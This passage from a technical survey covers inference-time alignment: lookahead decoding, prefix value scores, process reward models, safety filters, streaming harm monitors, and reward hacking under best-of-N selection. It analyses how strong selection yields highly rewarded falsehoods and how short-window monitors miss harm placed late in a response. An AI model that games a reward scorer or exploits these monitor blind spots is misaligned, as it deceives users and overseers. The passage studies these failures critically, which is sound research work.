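Lookahead helped most where the base model had no training for the task. When GPT-2 had to write questions containing given keywords, the share of keywords used rose from 90.6% to 100%, and people's overall rating on a three-point scale rose from 2.51 to 2.76. When a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote everyday sentences from lists of concepts, the share of concepts used rose only from 97.7% to 97.8%, and the rating rose from 2.50 to 2.59. In translation with required terms, the share of terms used rose from 95.1% to 95.8%.

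The name suggests only a resemblance to A\* because the method meets neither condition for A\*'s guarantee. It prunes like a beam search, so it cannot return to a prefix it has dropped. Its estimates also need not be admissible, since a few trial continuations can easily miss the best one.

With greedy lookahead, quality peaked at about five to seven tokens and then declined. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of approximating a long stretch of future text. As a single greedy continuation gets longer, it becomes less typical of what the decoder will eventually write.

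### The price of a few tokens

Even a short lookahead takes a lot of compute when the decoder repeats it at every token. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, using dialogues in which a user tries to get harmful answers. Their lookahead decoder extends each of three candidate next tokens by five more tokens and keeps the candidate that a reward model scores highest for harmlessness.

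They then tried two versions that use less compute. In one, a small model from the same family writes the lookahead tokens. In the other, which they call speculative, the small model drafts five tokens of the response itself. The large model checks the draft in a single pass, and the decoder keeps the tokens if they pass both this check and the reward model's. Otherwise, it goes back to choosing tokens more carefully.

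The table shows the share of responses that a separate safety model classified as harmless, with compute relative to greedy decoding in parentheses. The compute figures exclude the reward model, and the lower-compute versions use the smallest model tested in each family.

| Large model | Greedy | Lookahead | Lookahead by small model | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 80.3% (1) | 91.8% (14.7) | 89.7% (2.1) | 87.9% (1.2) |
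| Bloomz 7.1B | 72.1% (1) | 87.6% (14.0) | 85.8% (5.0) | 82.2% (4.3) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 91.8% (1) | 97.2% (15.4) | 97.3% (6.4) | 95.6% (2.9) |

Rollouts from a small model no longer show what the large model would write. Using the small model reduced performance by at most about two percentage points here, perhaps because the two models rarely differ much over five tokens. They could differ more over a full response.

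Short lookahead does not solve the problem of scoring unfinished text, because after five extra tokens the response is usually still incomplete when the reward model scores it.

### When k-step lookahead is optimal

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, study a decoder that finds the most probable block of K tokens, keeps the first T of them, and repeats. Their setup has no outside reward. The correct answer is a random draw from the model's own distribution, and the loss is the number of runs of N consecutive tokens in the decoder's output that differ from that draw. When N is 1, this is the number of wrong tokens, and when N is the full length of the output, it is 0 if every token is right and 1 otherwise.

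Their Theorem 4.4 shows that, ignoring ties, lookahead is optimal if and only if, at every step, the first T tokens of the most probable block match the next T tokens of the output with the lowest expected loss. This must hold for all prompts except a set with probability zero. The condition is close to a restatement of what "optimal" means, but it shows that the right horizon depends on the loss as well as on the model.

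A longer horizon can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A small version of one of their examples has four possible answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 41% |
| 011 | 10% |
| 110 | 24% |
| 111 | 25% |

Looking one digit ahead, the decoder starts with 0, which has a probability of 51%, and goes on to write 000, the most probable answer. Looking two digits ahead, it compares 00 at 41% with 11 at 49%, starts with 1, and ends with 111. Looking three digits ahead gives 000 again. If the goal is to get as many digits right as possible, none of these horizons gives the best output, which is 010, because 0, 1 and 0 are the most probable digits at the three positions. The model never writes 010 itself.

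Trauger and Tewari also prove that any decoder with access only to next-token probabilities needs exponentially many queries to be optimal for every model. When all next tokens are equally probable, any branch the decoder has not checked might lead to a better answer. A developer therefore has to choose a horizon by testing it on the task.

### Judging a step by what follows

A full rollout usually contributes only its final reward. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the whole continuation to a process reward model. This global perspective process reward model (GPRM) receives the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step, and all the steps that follow. It then writes an analysis of whether the current step fits the earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it helps solve the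 problem. The analysis ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The reason to complete a text before judging it is that long reasoning contains detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the later steps, the model marked the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when the later steps were included.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, first on solutions into which a much larger model had inserted errors, and then by reinforcement learning on human-labeled solutions. The labeled solutions stop at the first mistake, so a larger model wrote the missing continuations, and the team kept only those that reached a wrong answer. This part of the data therefore has no examples of a mistake that the solver later corrects, and GPRM may have learned to mark a step as wrong because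 the solution ends in a wrong answer.

On PRMBench, which tests for several kinds of faulty step, the smaller GPRM scored 73.9 and the best ordinary PRM, GenPRM-7B, scored 67.4. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error, both scored 74.3. The larger GPRM scored 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on ProcessBench, which puts it 7.2 and 1.5 points ahead of GenPRM-7B. The leads of 7.8 and 5.4 points reported in the abstract are over a weaker PRM.

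The judge can read later steps with little extra computation if they already exist, as in a finished solution or in best-of-N. In step-by-step search, the base model first has to complete every candidate. The next table compares the smaller GPRM, before reinforcement learning, with a version that does not see later steps. Token counts are per problem and include the tokens the judge reads and writes. The first row gives the average of the two benchmark scores, and the others give average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

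| Use | Tokens without future | Tokens with future | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in finished solutions | 17,555 | 19,253 | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| Best-of-8 | 140,442 | 162,755 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates per step | 152,327 | 261,532 | 48.6 | 55.0 |

In search, completing the text before judging it adds 72% to the tokens and 42% to the running time, for a gain of 6.4 points. The percentage increase in tokens is modest partly because the judge's analyses already use so many. If the scorer returned a number without an analysis, the same completions would add a much larger percentage.

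The gain may not come entirely from seeing later steps. The score of 61.6 in the first row matches the average for a version that sees neither later steps nor earlier verdicts. A version that lacks only the later steps averages about 64. If the search experiment used the same comparison, part of its 6.4-point gain comes from seeing earlier verdicts.

Search with GPRM also beat search with the best ordinary PRM by 5.6 points, though 2.5 of those points came from one problem set, AMC 2023. It beat best-of-8 with the same judge by 5 points, but it used 61% more tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not report best-of-N with an equal token budget, so some of that 5-point lead may come from the extra tokens.

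### Bias, variance and cost

A learned value is in effect a stored average of many earlier rollouts, so a decoder can use it without generating new ones. The learned value's errors differ from those of fresh rollouts.

| Method | Bias | Random error | Cost while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full random rollouts | None for the base model's average value | High, and halved only by four times as many rollouts | Many full texts |
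| One greedy rollout | Shows only one ending | None | One ending per candidate |
| Short lookahead | Depends on how well the scorer judges text at the end of the window | Usually lower than for full rollouts | A few tokens per candidate |
| Learned value | Whatever training got wrong | None, since the same prefix always gets the same score | One call to the scorer per candidate |

Averaging over more rollouts reduces the error in a score, but running a learned scorer again on the same text does not. Rollouts are therefore safer when the learned scorer might consistently overrate one kind of text. The learned scorer is better when there are many small choices and each must be scored with little compute.

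A decoder can combine the two by sampling a short continuation and applying the learned scorer where it ends. The average value of a prefix equals the mean of the average values a few tokens later, so if the scorer's error at that later point is always at most ε, the error of its mean score over many continuations is also at most ε. The combination helps when the scorer is more accurate on longer text.

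*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) gives some evidence that scores become more informative as text gets longer. On 50 prompts from the HH dialogues, the correlation between the reward model's score for a partial response and its score for the finished one rose steadily from block to block. Some of that rise is automatic, since a nearly finished response shares most of its words with the finished one.

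### Harm beyond the horizon

A decoder that looks five tokens ahead cannot take later tokens into account. Suppose a response to a dangerous request opens with a twenty-token disclaimer and then gives the instructions. At the start of the response, a five-token window covers only part of the disclaimer, and a harmlessness score may even favor that opening.

Choosing among candidates makes this worse. If the harm starts four tokens ahead in one candidate and six tokens ahead in another, the decoder picks the second, though it is no safer. Chess programs have the same weakness, known as the horizon effect, when they make delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss just beyond their search depth.

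The window moves forward with the text, so it eventually reaches the harm, but this helps only if the decoder can still fix the problem. A model can stop before giving dangerous instructions, but looking five tokens ahead will not let it repair a proof that began with a false assumption two pages earlier. Nakshatri and colleagues measured gains with a five-token window, which suggests that harmful responses in their dialogues were often recognizable early. Responses written to look harmless at first would be a much harder test.

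Some newer methods save computation by looking ahead only when they detect a difficulty, so they can miss problems that appear much later in the text. *DeepLook* (2026) starts a lookahead when the model's confidence drops, then picks the branch on which the model is most confident over a fixed window. A confident mistake never triggers a lookahead, and it would score well if something else triggered one. *MAXS* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, stops its rollouts when the candidates' rewards barely differ. This saves computation when the choice doesn't matter, but the rewards can also be similar because the candidates' differences lie beyond the window.

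A decoder can also take more text into account by choosing between larger blocks. With 50-token blocks, it compares 50 tokens of each candidate before choosing one, although it still doesn't account for what comes after them. Larger blocks require fewer choices and therefore fewer rollouts. But each block has to be good throughout, and the decoder cannot join the first half of one candidate to the second half of another.

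The ten-step problem in which each step is right half the time shows how these effects balance. Every row in the next table uses about the same compute, with eight rollouts per candidate, and larger blocks leave room for more candidates. The last column gives the success rate for the same candidates if the judge always recognized a correct block.

| Steps per block | Candidates per choice | Cost in full texts | Success, judged by rollouts | Success, perfect judge |
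|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 148 | 3% | 52% |
| 2 | 9 | 153 | 7% | 68% |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 13% | 38% |
| 10 (best-of-N) | 150 | 150 | 14% | 14% |

When rollouts are the judge, longer blocks do better, all the way up to best-of-N, because rollouts seldom succeed while much of the solution is still unwritten. But blocks of two steps do best with a perfect judge. If developers get better results from longer blocks, the reason may therefore be mainly that their judge is weak, rather than that the end of a longer block is a better place to make a choice.

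## From a high score to an aligned completion

Even a prefix scorer that makes no errors steers toward whatever the final reward measures. Let r(y) be the reward of the response the decoder wrote, and u(y) its true quality, meaning the number the user would give it after learning all the relevant facts. Let r_max and u_max be the highest reward and the highest quality of any response the base model could have written. The loss in quality, u_max − u(y), is the sum of two parts:

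prefix-score part = r_max − r(y)

reward part = [r(y) − u(y)] − [r_max − u_max]

The prefix-score part is the highest reward minus the reward of the written response. The reward part is the amount by which the written response's reward exceeds its quality, minus the amount by which the highest reward exceeds the highest quality.

Suppose that in the two-opening example, the ending of A with a reward of 1.0 is a confident falsehood with a true quality of 0, and every other reward is accurate. The highest true quality is then 0.4. A greedy decoder that uses average values picks B and gets 0.4. Its prefix-score part of 0.6 and reward part of −0.6 add up to a total loss of zero. If the decoder uses exact best reachable values instead, the prefix-score part falls to zero, but the decoder writes the falsehood, so the reward part and the total loss both rise to 0.4.

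Exact sampling from the target distribution has the same problem:

| | Unsteered | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Mean true quality | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Weak steering helps a little because it also favors B's better ending. Stronger steering mostly produces the falsehood.

### What differs from mathematics

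The reward part is usually small for math problems, because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Conversation has no such key, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that safety, politeness and tone are hard to specify as a single correct response, so developers ask people to compare responses instead. These comparisons are noisy and subjective, and they vary from person to person.

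Steering can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer, 40% prefer a gentle one, and the base model writes both equally often. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the blunt answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the target distribution gives the blunt answer 98% of the time.

A conversation also has several aims at once, so a developer might score each response as its helpfulness minus λ times its harm. If one response has 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harm, and another has 0.5 and 0, the more harmful response scores higher overall whenever λ is below 1.33. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* replaces a hand-picked λ with one computed from a stated safety constraint and a small calibration set. For decoders that choose token by token, the computed λ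 is only a heuristic. Of the decoding methods tested with it, best-of-N gave the best results.

Harm can also appear at the end of an otherwise harmless text. An answer about a medicine might explain its uses and side effects correctly, then give a dose ten times too high. A scorer that rates only the text so far will correctly score every prefix before the dose as harmless.

### Safety as a prefix value

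A better score for a safety constraint is V, the chance that the finished text will be safe. V is the average value of the finished text when safe texts have value 1 and unsafe texts have value 0. In the medicine example, V stays high while the base model is likely to give the right dose and drops to zero at the first wrong digit.

A decoder can use V to change its output or to stop generating. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, exclude every next token that would bring V below a threshold c and otherwise sample as the base model would. The table compares this filter with other uses of V for a prefix with three possible next tokens, using c = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

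| Method | Token with V = 0.95 | Token with V = 0.60 | Token with V = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Stopping below 0.5 | 70% | 20% | 10%, then stops |
| Filter | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Weight V | 84% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Weight exp(V/β) | 93% | 7% | 0.4% |

Exponential weighting cuts the middle token's share by two thirds, even though most of its continuations would end safely. The filter leaves the relative shares of the two acceptable tokens unchanged.

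With exact values, the filter would never finish an unsafe text if V is at least c at the start. V is the average of its values one token later, so at least one next token is always allowed. At the end of the text V is either 0 or 1, and the filter rejects 0. Any unsafe texts from the filter therefore come from errors in the learned scores or from considering too few candidate tokens. With exact values, weighting tokens by V, as FUDGE does, would also never produce an unsafe text.

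Einbinder and colleagues also bound how often the filter interferes with texts that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability p, the share of safe responses in which V ever falls below c is at most

[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p].

Among responses that end safely, the average of (1 − V)/V cannot rise from one token to the next. Ville's inequality therefore limits how often this ratio can grow to many times its starting value of (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.9, the chance that V ever falls to c in a safe response is at most 3% for c = 0.2, 11% for c = 0.5 and 44% for c = 0.8. Learned scores can violate this bound, so the method sets c by testing it on held-out safe responses.

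The same bound limits false alarms when a system stops instead of steering, but each false alarm does more harm, because stopping leaves the user with an incomplete answer, while the filter replaces a token and continues. One advantage of stopping is that the base model alone produced the text up to that point, so the decoder has not selected tokens whose safety the scorer overestimates.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to forecast the harm in a response's likely continuations. For each training prefix, four language models each wrote four endings, and a safety model scored them. StreamGuard flags a response after two risky predictions in a row. Of 813 unsafe responses, its largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. A monitor trained to detect when a text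 has already become unsafe flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless responses that resembled harmful ones.

These figures are weak evidence about harm that appears after the first sentence, because the first sentence was the unsafe one in 91% of the test responses. Only about 73 responses became unsafe later, and StreamGuard flagged about 60 responses overall either late or not at all. It could have failed on most of those 73 and still had the same totals.

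Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) leave a similar question open in *From Judgment to Interference*. They note that moderation models trained on complete texts do worse on partial ones. They trained a monitor on labels for whole responses and for individual tokens, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of a response. A monitor can do that only if most of the harmful responses in the test are recognizable early.

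In experiments by Einbinder and colleagues on three sets of safety prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on each set, while controlled decoding reached 91%, 80% and 89%. The filter kept most of its lead when they added random noise to the scores. But they ran controlled decoding at β = 5 in this comparison, a setting so weak that it raises the probability of the safest possible token relative to the least safe by at most a factor of 1.22. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the filter compares with strong exponential steering.

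### Too much selection on the final reward

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as selection gets stronger in best-of-N and similar methods, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It could therefore rise and then fall, as in the example with the falsehood, but it could not rise again.

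The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose responses are good if their reward lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good response 40% of the time with one sample, 60% with four, 7% with 32 and 63% with a thousand. The theorem needs a further condition to exclude such cases, for example that average quality changes direction at most once as the reward increases. Where that holds, a developer can use responses with trusted quality labels to look for the best N, using Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm.

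How much best-of-N can lose depends on how wrong the reward is and how rare good responses are. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward's error ε as the root mean square difference from the true reward over the base model's responses. Suppose one response in C is good. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in true reward is at most about

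C/N + ε√N.

More samples make a good response more likely to appear, which shrinks C/N, but they also include more of the rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.27 for 50 samples, 0.19 for 160 and 1.0 for 10,000.

A small average error gives little protection when N is large. If a reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point and scores the rest correctly, ε is 0.01. The chance of drawing an overrated response is less than 2% with best-of-160 but 63% with best-of-10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows with √N in some problems. This is a worst case, and purely random errors usually do less harm.

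Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, weights each response by

max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the weights average one. The weight grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so a rare response with a very high reward cannot dominate as easily. In the example with the falsehood, this rule at β = 0.1 gives a mean reward of 0.64 and a mean quality of 0.23. The ordinary target distribution with the same mean reward has a quality of only 0.13. Once N is large enough, the method's guarantee holds however many more samples it draws, and its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε, the best rate any method can achieve. The loss of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of N.

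In experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, best-of-N with a weak reward model lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the two methods raised accuracy by 13.1% and 12.4% respectively, so a better reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but a fixed N for best-of-N.

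A newer correction directly lowers the rewards of unfamiliar responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical GSM8K responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is large for responses unlike those it was trained on, and the correction subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. The table gives accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

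| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response works best.

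Part of the gain may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues report that the penalty favors responses that follow the required answer format. The MATH-500 accuracies are also suspiciously low, since Park and colleagues measured 22.6% for a single attempt by a Llama model a third the size. The grader may have rejected many correct answers for their format. If so, picking familiar-looking responses would raise accuracy without improving the mathematics. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment but have not tested it there.

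Both experiments selected among finished responses. A decoder guided by good prefix scores needs fewer candidates to reach a given reward, so it can also reach overrated responses with less computation.

### Steering at a few uncertain positions

Another way to limit the damage from a faulty score is to use it less often. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities at each step. Entropy is high when several tokens are about equally likely. When it exceeds a threshold, usually about 1.0, a value model scores the ten most probable tokens and the decoder reweights them; otherwise, the base model generates the next token without steering.

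Steering at 20% to 80% of tokens usually gave the best results, and steering at more tokens brought no gain or made responses worse. Steering at about 20% was enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Choosing the positions at random gave worse results, as did choosing only early positions for general instructions.

The scale of the scores may explain why steering every token can hurt. At β = 1, a token with a 1% base probability becomes as likely as one with 99% if its score is 4.6 points higher. An error of that size is plausible when average rewards differ by 20 points between models, and it would force in an unlikely word where the base model put nearly all its probability on another.

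The value model's training allows such errors. Its loss requires only that the prefix scores in a response average to the final reward, so many different patterns of scores along the text fit equally well. It still worked better than ordinary regression. With every token steered, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 5.5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.1 for regression, 1.8 without steering, and −9.6 for ARGS.

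Like DeepLook, this method misses mistakes that the base model makes with high confidence, such as a wrong dose. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later on. Their experiments also stopped every response at 256 tokens, so the results could not include harm beyond that point.

### Who judged the result

A judge can reveal only errors that it does not share with the score used for steering. When the steering reward is also the judge, as in the main ARGS result, a higher score shows that the decoder found text that the reward model scores highly. This measures the prefix-score part of the loss but not the reward part.

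Evaluating completions with a copy or close relative of the training judge adds little evidence that they are aligned. In the value-filtering experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled the training responses as safe or unsafe and also judged the final responses. The results show that filtering produces more responses that this model labels safe. If it wrongly labels some kind of response as safe, both the scorer and the evaluation will make the same mistake.

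Hu and colleagues used two judges, which makes the problem visible. Their value model learned from a reward model in the Skywork family, and their main judge was another Skywork model. GPT-4o then rated 100 responses per test from 1 to 10. Here are the average scores for general instructions:

| Base model and judge | Unsteered | Every token steered | Selected tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Skywork | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
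| Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-4o | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, Skywork | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agreement between judges helps rule out reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is a clear exception to this agreement. Steering every token raised its Skywork score by 7.3 points, but its GPT-4o rating did not improve. Steering selected tokens raised its GPT-4o rating by half a point. On harmful requests, both judges rated steered responses well above unsteered ones for all three models.

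A judge from another developer gives stronger evidence, though language models can share biases, such as favoring long or confident answers. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, a Skywork reward model steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged helpfulness. The unsteered model scored 8.03. ARGS, which scores every token with the full-response reward model, raised this only to 8.12, while using the same reward model to choose the best of 64 finished responses raised it to 8.67.

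Researchers can also define the true reward themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and generated artificial preferences from them. They trained a small GPT-2 model on those preferences, used the resulting change in its probabilities to steer larger models, and scored the results with the original reward model. This setup can measure exactly how much true reward is lost between the preferences and the finished text, but only for an artificial goal that may be much simpler than human values.

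The same work tested steering on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and the results are corrected for length. Guidance from a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 34.4% to 37.9%. The correction removes the known bias of model judges toward longer responses, but other biases may remain.

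People are the most direct judges of what people want, but the main results of these alignment experiments all came from model judges. Human ratings also have limits. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 independent comparisons. Ratings can establish which response people prefer after reading it, but raters may not notice a wrong dose in the last line unless they know the right one. Finding a factual error like that may require an expert or a reference source.

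A developer can check whether the prefix scorer or the reward needs work by increasing the steering strength step by step and scoring the finished responses with both the steering reward and an independent judge. If both scores fall, the prefix scores are steering the decoder away from high rewards, as happened with ARGS at high weights. If the steering reward keeps rising while the independent score falls, as in the best-of-N experiments of Huang and colleagues, a better prefix scorer would only make the independent score fall faster.
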